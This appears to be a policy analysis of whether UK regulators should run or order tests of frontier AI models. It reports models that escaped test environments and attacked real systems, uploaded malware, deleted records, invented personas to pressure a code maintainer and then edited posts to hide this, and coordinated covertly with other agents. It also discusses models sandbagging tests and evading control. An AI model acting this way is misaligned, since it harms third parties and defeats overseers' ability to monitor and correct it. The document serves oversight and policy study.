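Secret questions also stay useful for longer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on a test of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely shared ones, learning the test instead of the skill. Scale has an interest in saying so because it builds such tests, but the point is sound. A regulator that gives its questions to a provider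 can't be sure of being able to reuse them.

This reason applies to only part of the field. Much chemistry and hacking knowledge is already public, and when a competent graduate student could write the questions, the regulator can watch the test instead of running it.

#### The provider gains from a weak result

A company that tests its own system has a conflict of interest, which is much more serious when the result also depends on effort that nobody can see. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who set up AISI, told the paper that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Taken literally, that would rule out every provider-run test, since almost any company would like to pass.

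Ofcom can let a photo site test its own image filter because the staff can't change the result by trying less hard. In a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon, the provider's staff have a reason to try less hard, since success could delay the model's release or bring the provider stricter duties. An official watching them fail couldn't tell whether a more motivated team would have succeeded.

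Companies sometimes want high scores, because an impressive hacking result can attract customers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt when models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. A regulator should work out in each case whether the provider would benefit from a high score or a low one. If a provider would benefit from a high score but reports a low one, the regulator has more reason to believe it.

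#### The next question depends on the last answer

A notice can specify a script for a test, but some tests can't be scripted because the tester decides what to try next based on the model's answers. AISI's experts use two kinds of this open-ended probing. In scenario-based probing, they check whether a model can help with each known step of, for example, a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they give the model a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.

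The anthrax session shows why this kind of testing works badly when the regulator can only watch. The experts changed their approach as soon as the model refused. An Ofcom official could only ask the provider's employee to do so, and the employee could reasonably say that the notice didn't cover it.

#### The provider's earlier results are in dispute

Repeating a test with the same staff and methods is unlikely to settle whether the staff or the methods were at fault. For example, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests because they apparently believed the systems were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning.

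In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence that the target was real. The model kept attacking when they made this evidence clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company had also missed a fourth incident, which it found while gathering transcripts for METR.

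Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. But a regulator watching the July review would have seen the same transcripts and probably accepted the same explanation. To do better, it would have had to re-run the model from the middle of the incident with altered evidence, which requires access that an observer doesn't have.

A new test won't resolve a dispute over what agreed scores imply, such as the one about METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

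### What it costs the regulator

Running tests takes a lot of staff and money, including money for computing power. AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Few regulators could hire a similar team, and one that tried would probably recruit from AISI.

A regulator without enough skill could do harm by running the test. If its staff miss a dangerous ability, the provider can cite the official result as evidence that the model is safe. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a model as safe, but the public may still treat a government test that found nothing as a certification.

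#### Leaks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks of giving outsiders access to a model, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen logins and access that continues after the test has finished. The report, which Google supported, does not cover tests by government regulators, but a login stolen from a regulator would do the same damage. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside contractor (OECD, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

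The testers' own notes are also sensitive. If a regulator finds a reliable way past a model's safeguards, an attacker could use its notes to do the same. Even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to someone who analyses enough of them.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as expiring accounts, records of everything a tester does, and on-site escorts and reading rooms. They argue that outside testers could safely have grey-box access now. That seems plausible for a few well-run testers, but less so as more bodies in more countries ask for the same access, since a leak could come from any of them.

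#### Duplicated work

A developer that sells worldwide could face similar tests from the UK, the EU and the US, each with its own questions and deadlines, and would need staff to prepare the model and answer queries for each one. Governments can share some of the work. The AI Security Institute reports that the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some duplication is worthwhile, because two teams that work separately may find different weaknesses.

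### When the test itself does the damage

In the summer of 2026, developers, a contractor and a government institute all disclosed that models under test had attacked real systems.

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 21 July. Several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages. They reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which later recovered records of about 17,600 of the models' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

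Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents. All of them happened in cyber security exercises built by an outside partner, which Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) identifies as Irregular, a private testing firm. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

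- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. In most re-runs it carried on.
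- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

OpenAI found that the same kind of mistake at Irregular had also let OpenAI's models reach the internet. Irregular traced its customers' incidents to a single exercise.

#### The incident at AISI

AISI's case differs because AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

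The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

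AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm. It accepted much of the responsibility. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. AISI's staff had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so the security team caught the traffic through general monitoring. AISI admits that in several cases the agent would have succeeded if a person had not been alert.

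#### What follows for regulators

OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, and the contractor's mistake affected two of the best-resourced developers in the world, so the incidents don't show that providers run tests more safely than regulators would. The incidents all arose from testing, and a capability test needs a model without its safeguards. The version most informative to a regulator is therefore also the most likely to cause damage. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers on its released Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

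Cutting the model off from the internet would be safer, but the results would be less realistic because real attackers use the internet. As a compromise, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that US agencies published similar voluntary advice later that month, which included using a strict list of permitted connections and having a working way to shut the agents down.

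The pause lasted about two months. A regulator required to test every new model before release would have had to delay releases for that long or allow them to be released untested.

A sealed environment can also fail by revealing who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated space for running software, on its own research platform. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. An agent that can detect that a government is testing it may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

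It is also unclear who should pay when a test harms an outsider. In a provider-run test, the provider builds the environment and runs the model. If a regulator orders the provider to remove the safeguards and then accidentally lets the model out of the test environment, the provider could fairly say that it had no choice. The regulator might reply that the provider built a model that attacks outsiders. If a contractor set up the test incorrectly, the dispute would involve the contractor too. SC Media's commentary suggests that testers record how they configured each run, so that anyone can check months later whether a newly discovered fault affected it. A court would need the same record to decide who was responsible.

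### Options in between

A regulator can get some of the benefits of running a test without taking on all of the risks.

#### Directing the provider's staff on site

Officials could sit with the provider's engineers, see each result and decide what to try next, while the engineers operate the system. The weights stay with the provider, which handles containment because it knows its own systems. This arrangement allows open-ended probing and removes much of the concern that the provider won't try hard enough, because the regulator supplies the ideas. It may even work better than the regulator testing alone, since the engineers know how to get the best performance from their model.

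A test run by the provider's engineers doesn't protect secret questions, because the engineers would see them. To keep the questions secret, officials would have to type them in personally on a machine that the provider doesn't log. Tests run by the provider's engineers also tie up skilled people on both sides. AISI estimates that a full expert test takes several weeks, so officials would need desks at the provider's offices for that long.

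#### Appointing an expert

An expert could run the test for a regulator that lacks the staff, as a skilled person perhaps could for Ofcom. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the 2026 incidents suggests what the terms might look like. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend. It gets transcripts from outside the incident period and can interview employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, whereas an expert appointed under a statute could insist on them.

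The pool of experts is small. Irregular's faulty exercise affected at least two customers, so a regulator that relied on one popular contractor could end up with the same mistake in every test. An expert would also need security clearance to handle secret questions, and the state might still prefer not to share the most sensitive ones.

#### Checking a sample

The provider could run the whole test while officials watch, and the regulator could then repeat a random part of it on its own. For example, a provider might report solving 100 of 500 hacking tasks, or 20 per cent. The regulator picks 50 of the tasks at random, a tenth of the total, attempts them with its own prompts and tools, and solves 20, or 40 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 54 per cent, so the provider's figure is almost certainly too low.

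If the regulator also solved about 20 per cent, it would have some assurance that the provider tried as hard as a competent outsider would. It still could not rule out that both teams had missed something. The sample also has to contain tasks the regulator is willing to show the provider.

### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method depends on what the regulator wants to know. If more than one method would work, it makes sense to start with the cheapest, and to read the provider's records before running any test.

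| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the provider decide that a risk was acceptable? | Document demand | Only the records show what managers knew and how they reasoned |
| How often do agents misbehave in everyday work? | Document demand, with a random sample of raw logs | Rare behaviour shows up in millions of real sessions but seldom in a short test |
| Is AI speeding up the provider's research? | Document demand, with interviews | The answer depends on the whole company's output over years |
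| Does a filter catch a known set of harmful material? | Watched test | Each input has a right answer, so the staff's ingenuity hardly matters |
| Does a particular instruction or fix change how the model behaves? | Watched test | The regulator can write the paired runs into the notice in advance |
| Can the provider reproduce a score it has published? | Watched test | The method is already fixed, and the provider wants to succeed |
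| How long would the safeguards hold against a skilled attacker? | Regulator-run test on the public version | Each attempt depends on how the last one failed |
| Could the model help someone to make a chemical or biological weapon? | Regulator-run test with the safeguards removed | The best questions are secret, and the provider gains from a low score |
| Is the model, or its developer, hiding an ability? | Regulator-run test with further training | A provider that hid the ability can't be trusted to bring it out |
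| Whose result is right when the provider and an outside tester disagree? | Regulator-run test, or one by an expert with no stake in the answer | Another run by either side would leave the dispute where it was |

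## Proposals to require tests of frontier models in UK law

AISI needs developers' agreement to access frontier models, and in September 2026 it reportedly lacked access to several new ones. That summer and autumn, peers, ministers and a committee of MPs each proposed legal powers over AI, but only some of those powers would let anyone order or run a test.

### How AISI lost access and got it back

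In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the UK's ability to test frontier models before release "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that he would consider a law requiring tests if that came to seem the right approach, but that for now he cared more about public safety than about how it was achieved.

The mechanism failed the next month. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US labs had done their own testing. Infosecurity Magazine goes further, reporting that the administration had blocked access for any testing body outside the US. A company can legally decline a request but not an order, though the difference mattered less to AISI, which had no legal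 right to the models in either case.

The US government can give orders of this kind. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic within days of the public release of Fable 5. The department cited reports that people could override the model's guardrails, and told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and disabled the most powerful version.

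Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI. The talks had included a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The president's reported request, however, went to OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI did test Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release, so it evidently had access to models from at least one of those two companies.

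Ministers can fairly say that diplomacy solved the problem within weeks. But it could happen again, and a test is sometimes useful only for a few weeks.

### Amendments to give AISI legal powers

Peers had already tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill to give AISI's work a basis in law. The Bill updates the security rules that twelve regulators enforce, each in its own sector, for essential services such as energy, water and health. Its first draft set no standards for AI. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September, a few weeks after developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems.

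Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a clause called "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Judging by its title, the clause would have made a big change by letting AISI set requirements, check whether companies met them and act if they did not, instead of depending on invitations. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains a linked amendment on regulations made under the clause, so ministers would apparently have filled in at least some of the detail later.

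The wording of the ICO's powers suggests that a power to inspect does not necessarily include a power to test. If Parliament wanted AISI's staff to run a model themselves, it would be safer for the clause to say so. Parliament would also need to decide whether a developer must supply a version of the model with the refusals removed.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer, proposed three more amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links them to the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's set-up was supposed to keep about 1,200 AI agents apart, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

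That incident is a better argument for inspection than for testing. The agents were already in a test, and the developer's controls on it failed. A government test of the same models might have revealed that they would attack an outside company, but an inspector could have checked the isolation and monitoring that failed.

#### Why ministers resisted

Mondaq reports that the government rejected Lord Birt's proposal for a single cyber regulator, and that some people in government did not want the Bill to become an omnibus. That concern has some merit, because a power to test frontier models would need its own definitions, security rules and rights of appeal, which would fit poorly in a Bill about power stations and water companies.

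However, the government was itself widening the Bill. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which took over the Bill when the government abolished its science department, proposed 64 amendments. The better argument against adding a power to test was therefore probably about AI rather than the Bill's size.

#### A power over customers

One group of government amendments could affect AI developers indirectly. These amendments would let the Secretary of State give a "vendor-related direction" to an organisation that provides an essential service, if a product or service it buys could put national security at risk. The direction could restrict or ban the use of the product, whether or not the vendor was based in the UK. The explanatory statements to these amendments do not mention AI.

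A direction can require the customer to do "a particular thing" and to provide information. Ministers might therefore be able to order an energy company to test the AI model it uses and report the results, if the order was necessary and proportionate. But the company would have only a customer's access, so its test could show little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Ministers would have more influence if they barred the company from using the model, because the developer would then have a commercial reason to let the government examine it, though no duty to do so.

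### The government's clause on AI incidents

On 12 October, Narayan said only that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI risks. He mentioned identifying and reporting near misses, and making sure people could properly understand AI incidents afterwards. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said this amounted to "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later the government tabled a new clause.

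Press accounts of the clause differ sharply on testing.

| Account | What the clause would let the government do | Trigger mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, in UnHerd | Inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models | None |
| Telecompaper | Better understand how AI cyber security incidents happen, and stop them happening again | An incident |
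| Miller, for LBC | Gather information | An incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent |

Smith (2026) wrote *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* on 24 October, before the Lords had debated the clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarised the government's announcement. Miller wrote *Cyber security* after MPs had debated the Bill in November, and complained that the clause did too little.

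The accounts are compatible if inspections or tests can be used only after an incident, to find out what happened. Smith would then be right about the tools, but she leaves out the condition for using them, which makes the power sound much broader than it is. If the clause covers only information in the ordinary sense, she is also wrong about testing. She overstates the clause's novelty too, because the British state could already regulate AI. Ofcom was already investigating what people had done with Grok on X.

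On Smith's reading, either the government or the developer could run a test. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, so ministers may not yet have decided who would do what.

The clause could reach developers through the companies they supply. Smith points out that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, one of the categories the Bill regulates. But a supplier gets that status only if a regulator designates it, so a developer would not become a critical supplier simply by selling a subscription to a power station.

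#### What the clause could do after an incident

If an agent escaped while its developer was testing it and broke into a water company's systems, the government would want the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact model version. It might then want to know whether the agent would have stopped if it had clearer evidence that the target was real. Anthropic answered that question about its own incident by re-running Mythos 5 with altered evidence. The government could order such a re-run only if its power covered information that does not yet exist, as the words "obtain or generate" do in the Online Safety Act. Without a similar phrase, the developer could hand over its records and refuse to run any new tests.

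The trigger is also vague. Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. In AISI's own incident in July, for example, AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, so it is arguable whether it lost oversight of the agents or never had any.

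Even on a generous reading, the clause would not have helped AISI in September. The developers were withholding new models that had caused no known incident, so the government would have had nothing to investigate. Smith complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to scrutinise the clause, in the Lords. MPs debated it afterwards, but the minister's answer to Onwurah suggests that the government had not yet worked out the details. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as "upcoming" in early December, and it had apparently not become law.

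### What the MPs' committee wants

The fullest proposal for compulsory testing came from a cross-party committee of MPs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of a statutory power to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims.

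The committee praises AISI but says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI's agreements worked perfectly, AISI would have no power to stop a developer from releasing a model that AISI had tested and judged dangerous.

According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Developers of systems designated as high-risk would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". The regulator could require this verification, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or forbid a release. The rules would apply while a developer was still building a system, unlike the EU's rules as the Commission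 official quoted earlier understood them.

Outside evaluators would therefore run the tests on the regulator's orders. The value of the tests would depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. An evaluator could verify a claim by reading a single internal document, as METR did in one of its reviews, or by spending weeks with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Only the second would provide much evidence for a claim that a model can't help to make a weapon. The committee's Bill would need to match the evaluator's access to the claim being checked.

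#### Who decides what counts as safe

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Verification alone would not make the thresholds consistent. If an evaluator confirmed that one company's model met a lax threshold and that another's narrowly missed a strict one, the public would be worse informed about which model was more dangerous.

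The committee therefore wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. This division seems sensible, but a threshold in law would need to specify the testers' tools, budget and number of attempts as well as a score.

#### How often to test again

A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. The committee is right that a single test before release is not enough, since a model can improve quickly after its launch, as Mythos Preview did. But reassessments could take up much of the evaluators' time. If a developer made six material changes a year and each reassessment took four weeks, an evaluation team would spend 24 weeks a year on that developer. Three such developers would take 72 weeks, more than a single team could do in a year. The regulator would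 probably have to allow short checks for most changes and reserve full tests for the largest.

The committee's recommendations do not bind ministers, who normally reply to such reports within two months.

#### A ban that would depend on tests

A separate private member's bill would ban the most powerful systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines artificial superintelligence partly by a system's capability to neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible for it. Someone would have to establish that a system had this capability before the ban could apply. Testing a system that had it could be dangerous, and a negative result could be unconvincing because a system able to evade human control might also be able to underperform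 deliberately. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources used to build such a system, which could be done without testing the system itself.

### Whether compulsion would cost the UK access

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, suggested in a speech that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. The next day the BBC asked Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, whether the law could force them to. He replied that the UK might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Most frontier development happens in the United States, with China some way behind, and Reynolds thought having rules and "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having the companies and no rules.

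Reynolds and Metreweli have similar aims but disagree about whether a national law should come first. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and he intends to pursue this when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The committee also wants an international agreement but doesn't want UK safeguards to wait for it.

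The objection covers both the access that British businesses, public services and individuals have to released models and AISI's access to models before release.

#### Access for customers

Losing access to released models would harm the UK. The government has used frontier AI in two pilot programmes to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. If attackers had the newest models and British defenders did not, the country could be less safe than it was before the law.

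It is much harder to say how likely developers would be to leave. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so most of its 7 per cent must have had other causes. If the EU's stricter rules explained all of the difference between the UK and EU figures, they would account for about four releases in 100.

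That comparison may understate the risk to the UK. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so developers had not yet felt their full effect. The EU is also a much larger market, and a company might accept rules there that it would not accept for Britain alone. But a requirement to run some tests is less demanding than the whole AI Act. Nation.Cymru's account of the interview mentions no developer that has threatened to withdraw.

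#### Access for testers

AISI's access to unreleased models is easier to lose, because a developer that refuses a test today loses only goodwill. If the law required tests, a developer that refused would have to break the law or stop selling in the UK. Reynolds worries that some would stop selling there. The law's supporters can reply that most would rather run the tests.

Neither side has settled what happens when the pressure comes from Washington, as it did in September. If a British regulator ordered Anthropic to let AISI test a model, and the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreign nationals use it, Anthropic couldn't obey both. It would almost certainly obey the US government, because its staff and computers are in the US. A British law might help against an informal request from the White House, because the company could answer that it had a legal duty, but it wouldn't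 help against a formal order.

#### Access on paper

Compulsion is more likely to make developers cooperate less than to make them leave. A developer that has volunteered deep access, as OpenAI has, might respond to a statutory demand by giving the evaluators only what the demand listed and having its lawyers check every answer. The committee's plan to keep the regulator separate from AISI would reduce this risk, whereas Lord Clement-Jones's clause would have made AISI, the tester developers trust, into the enforcer. But developers would know that even a separate regulator would rely on AISI's evidence.

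Voluntary access has the reverse problem, because an institute that could lose its access has a reason to be gentle with the companies that provide it. There is no public sign that AISI has been gentle, and it has published some very unflattering findings, but the public can't see what it leaves out.

### Whether provider-run tests would meet the objection

Reynolds was asked about independent testing. The UK could instead create a narrower power, closer to Ofcom's, to order a developer's own staff to run a specified test and report the results. No outsider would need a login or the model's weights. The table compares how the three arrangements would probably fare in different disputes.

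| Dispute | Voluntary testing | Legal right to test the model directly | Legal power to order provider-run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer refuses for its own reasons | AISI gets nothing | The developer gives access, breaks the law or leaves the UK market | The same choice, but compliance costs the developer much less |
| The White House asks the developer to wait | AISI waits | The developer has to defy one government or the other | The developer can run the test and send results without sharing the model |
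| A US order bars foreign nationals from using the model | AISI gets nothing | The developer probably obeys the US order | Results may still be lawful, unless the order covers them too |

The narrower power would accommodate the reported American request fairly well. Trump apparently wanted US testers to go first, and a British notice could set its deadline for after they had finished. Written totals would also be easier to reconcile with an export order than a watched test, in which a foreign official would see the model's answers as they appeared.

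The developer would still have other reasons to object. Its engineers would have to run the test, and if the law required results before release, a long test could delay the launch. The regulator could save time by letting developers run its tasks alongside their own pre-release tests. It could also accept results after release, but they would come too late to affect the most important decision, whether to release the model.

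Reynolds might still not be satisfied. Nation.Cymru quotes him objecting to "a regulatory, a legal step", and a developer that dislikes British law on principle could object to a small duty as the start of larger ones. But a developer that would leave the UK over a test that its own staff would run would presumably leave the EU too, where the Commission can run the test itself.

This power matters mainly for closed models. The committee points out that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test these models, so neither the law nor the threat of withdrawal makes much difference to that testing.

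#### A fallback for when cooperation fails

Tests run by the developer would be a poor substitute where AISI already has deeper access, because AISI would have to show the developer its secret questions and rely on the developer's staff to elicit the model's capabilities.

Parliament could instead make the power a fallback, so that the regulator could order a test only if, by a set date before release, the developer had not given AISI the access it asked for. The CMA's power to supervise a firm's test is similar, because it applies only after the firm has failed to comply.

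In September, under this arrangement, the regulator might have sent OpenAI and Anthropic 300 hacking tasks in an encrypted file. It would have specified the budget and the number of attempts, and asked for results within four weeks of the end of US testing. The government would have learned from the scores roughly how capable the new models were at cyber attacks, but much less about biological weapons.

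A fallback could also tempt developers to cooperate less. A company that found it easier to run a few hundred tasks than to host AISI's experts for several weeks could turn AISI down and wait for the notice. To prevent that, the regulator would have to make the ordered test at least as much work as the voluntary one, for example by requiring several budgets, further training on worked answers and complete logs. But heavier demands would give developers more reason to do what Reynolds fears.
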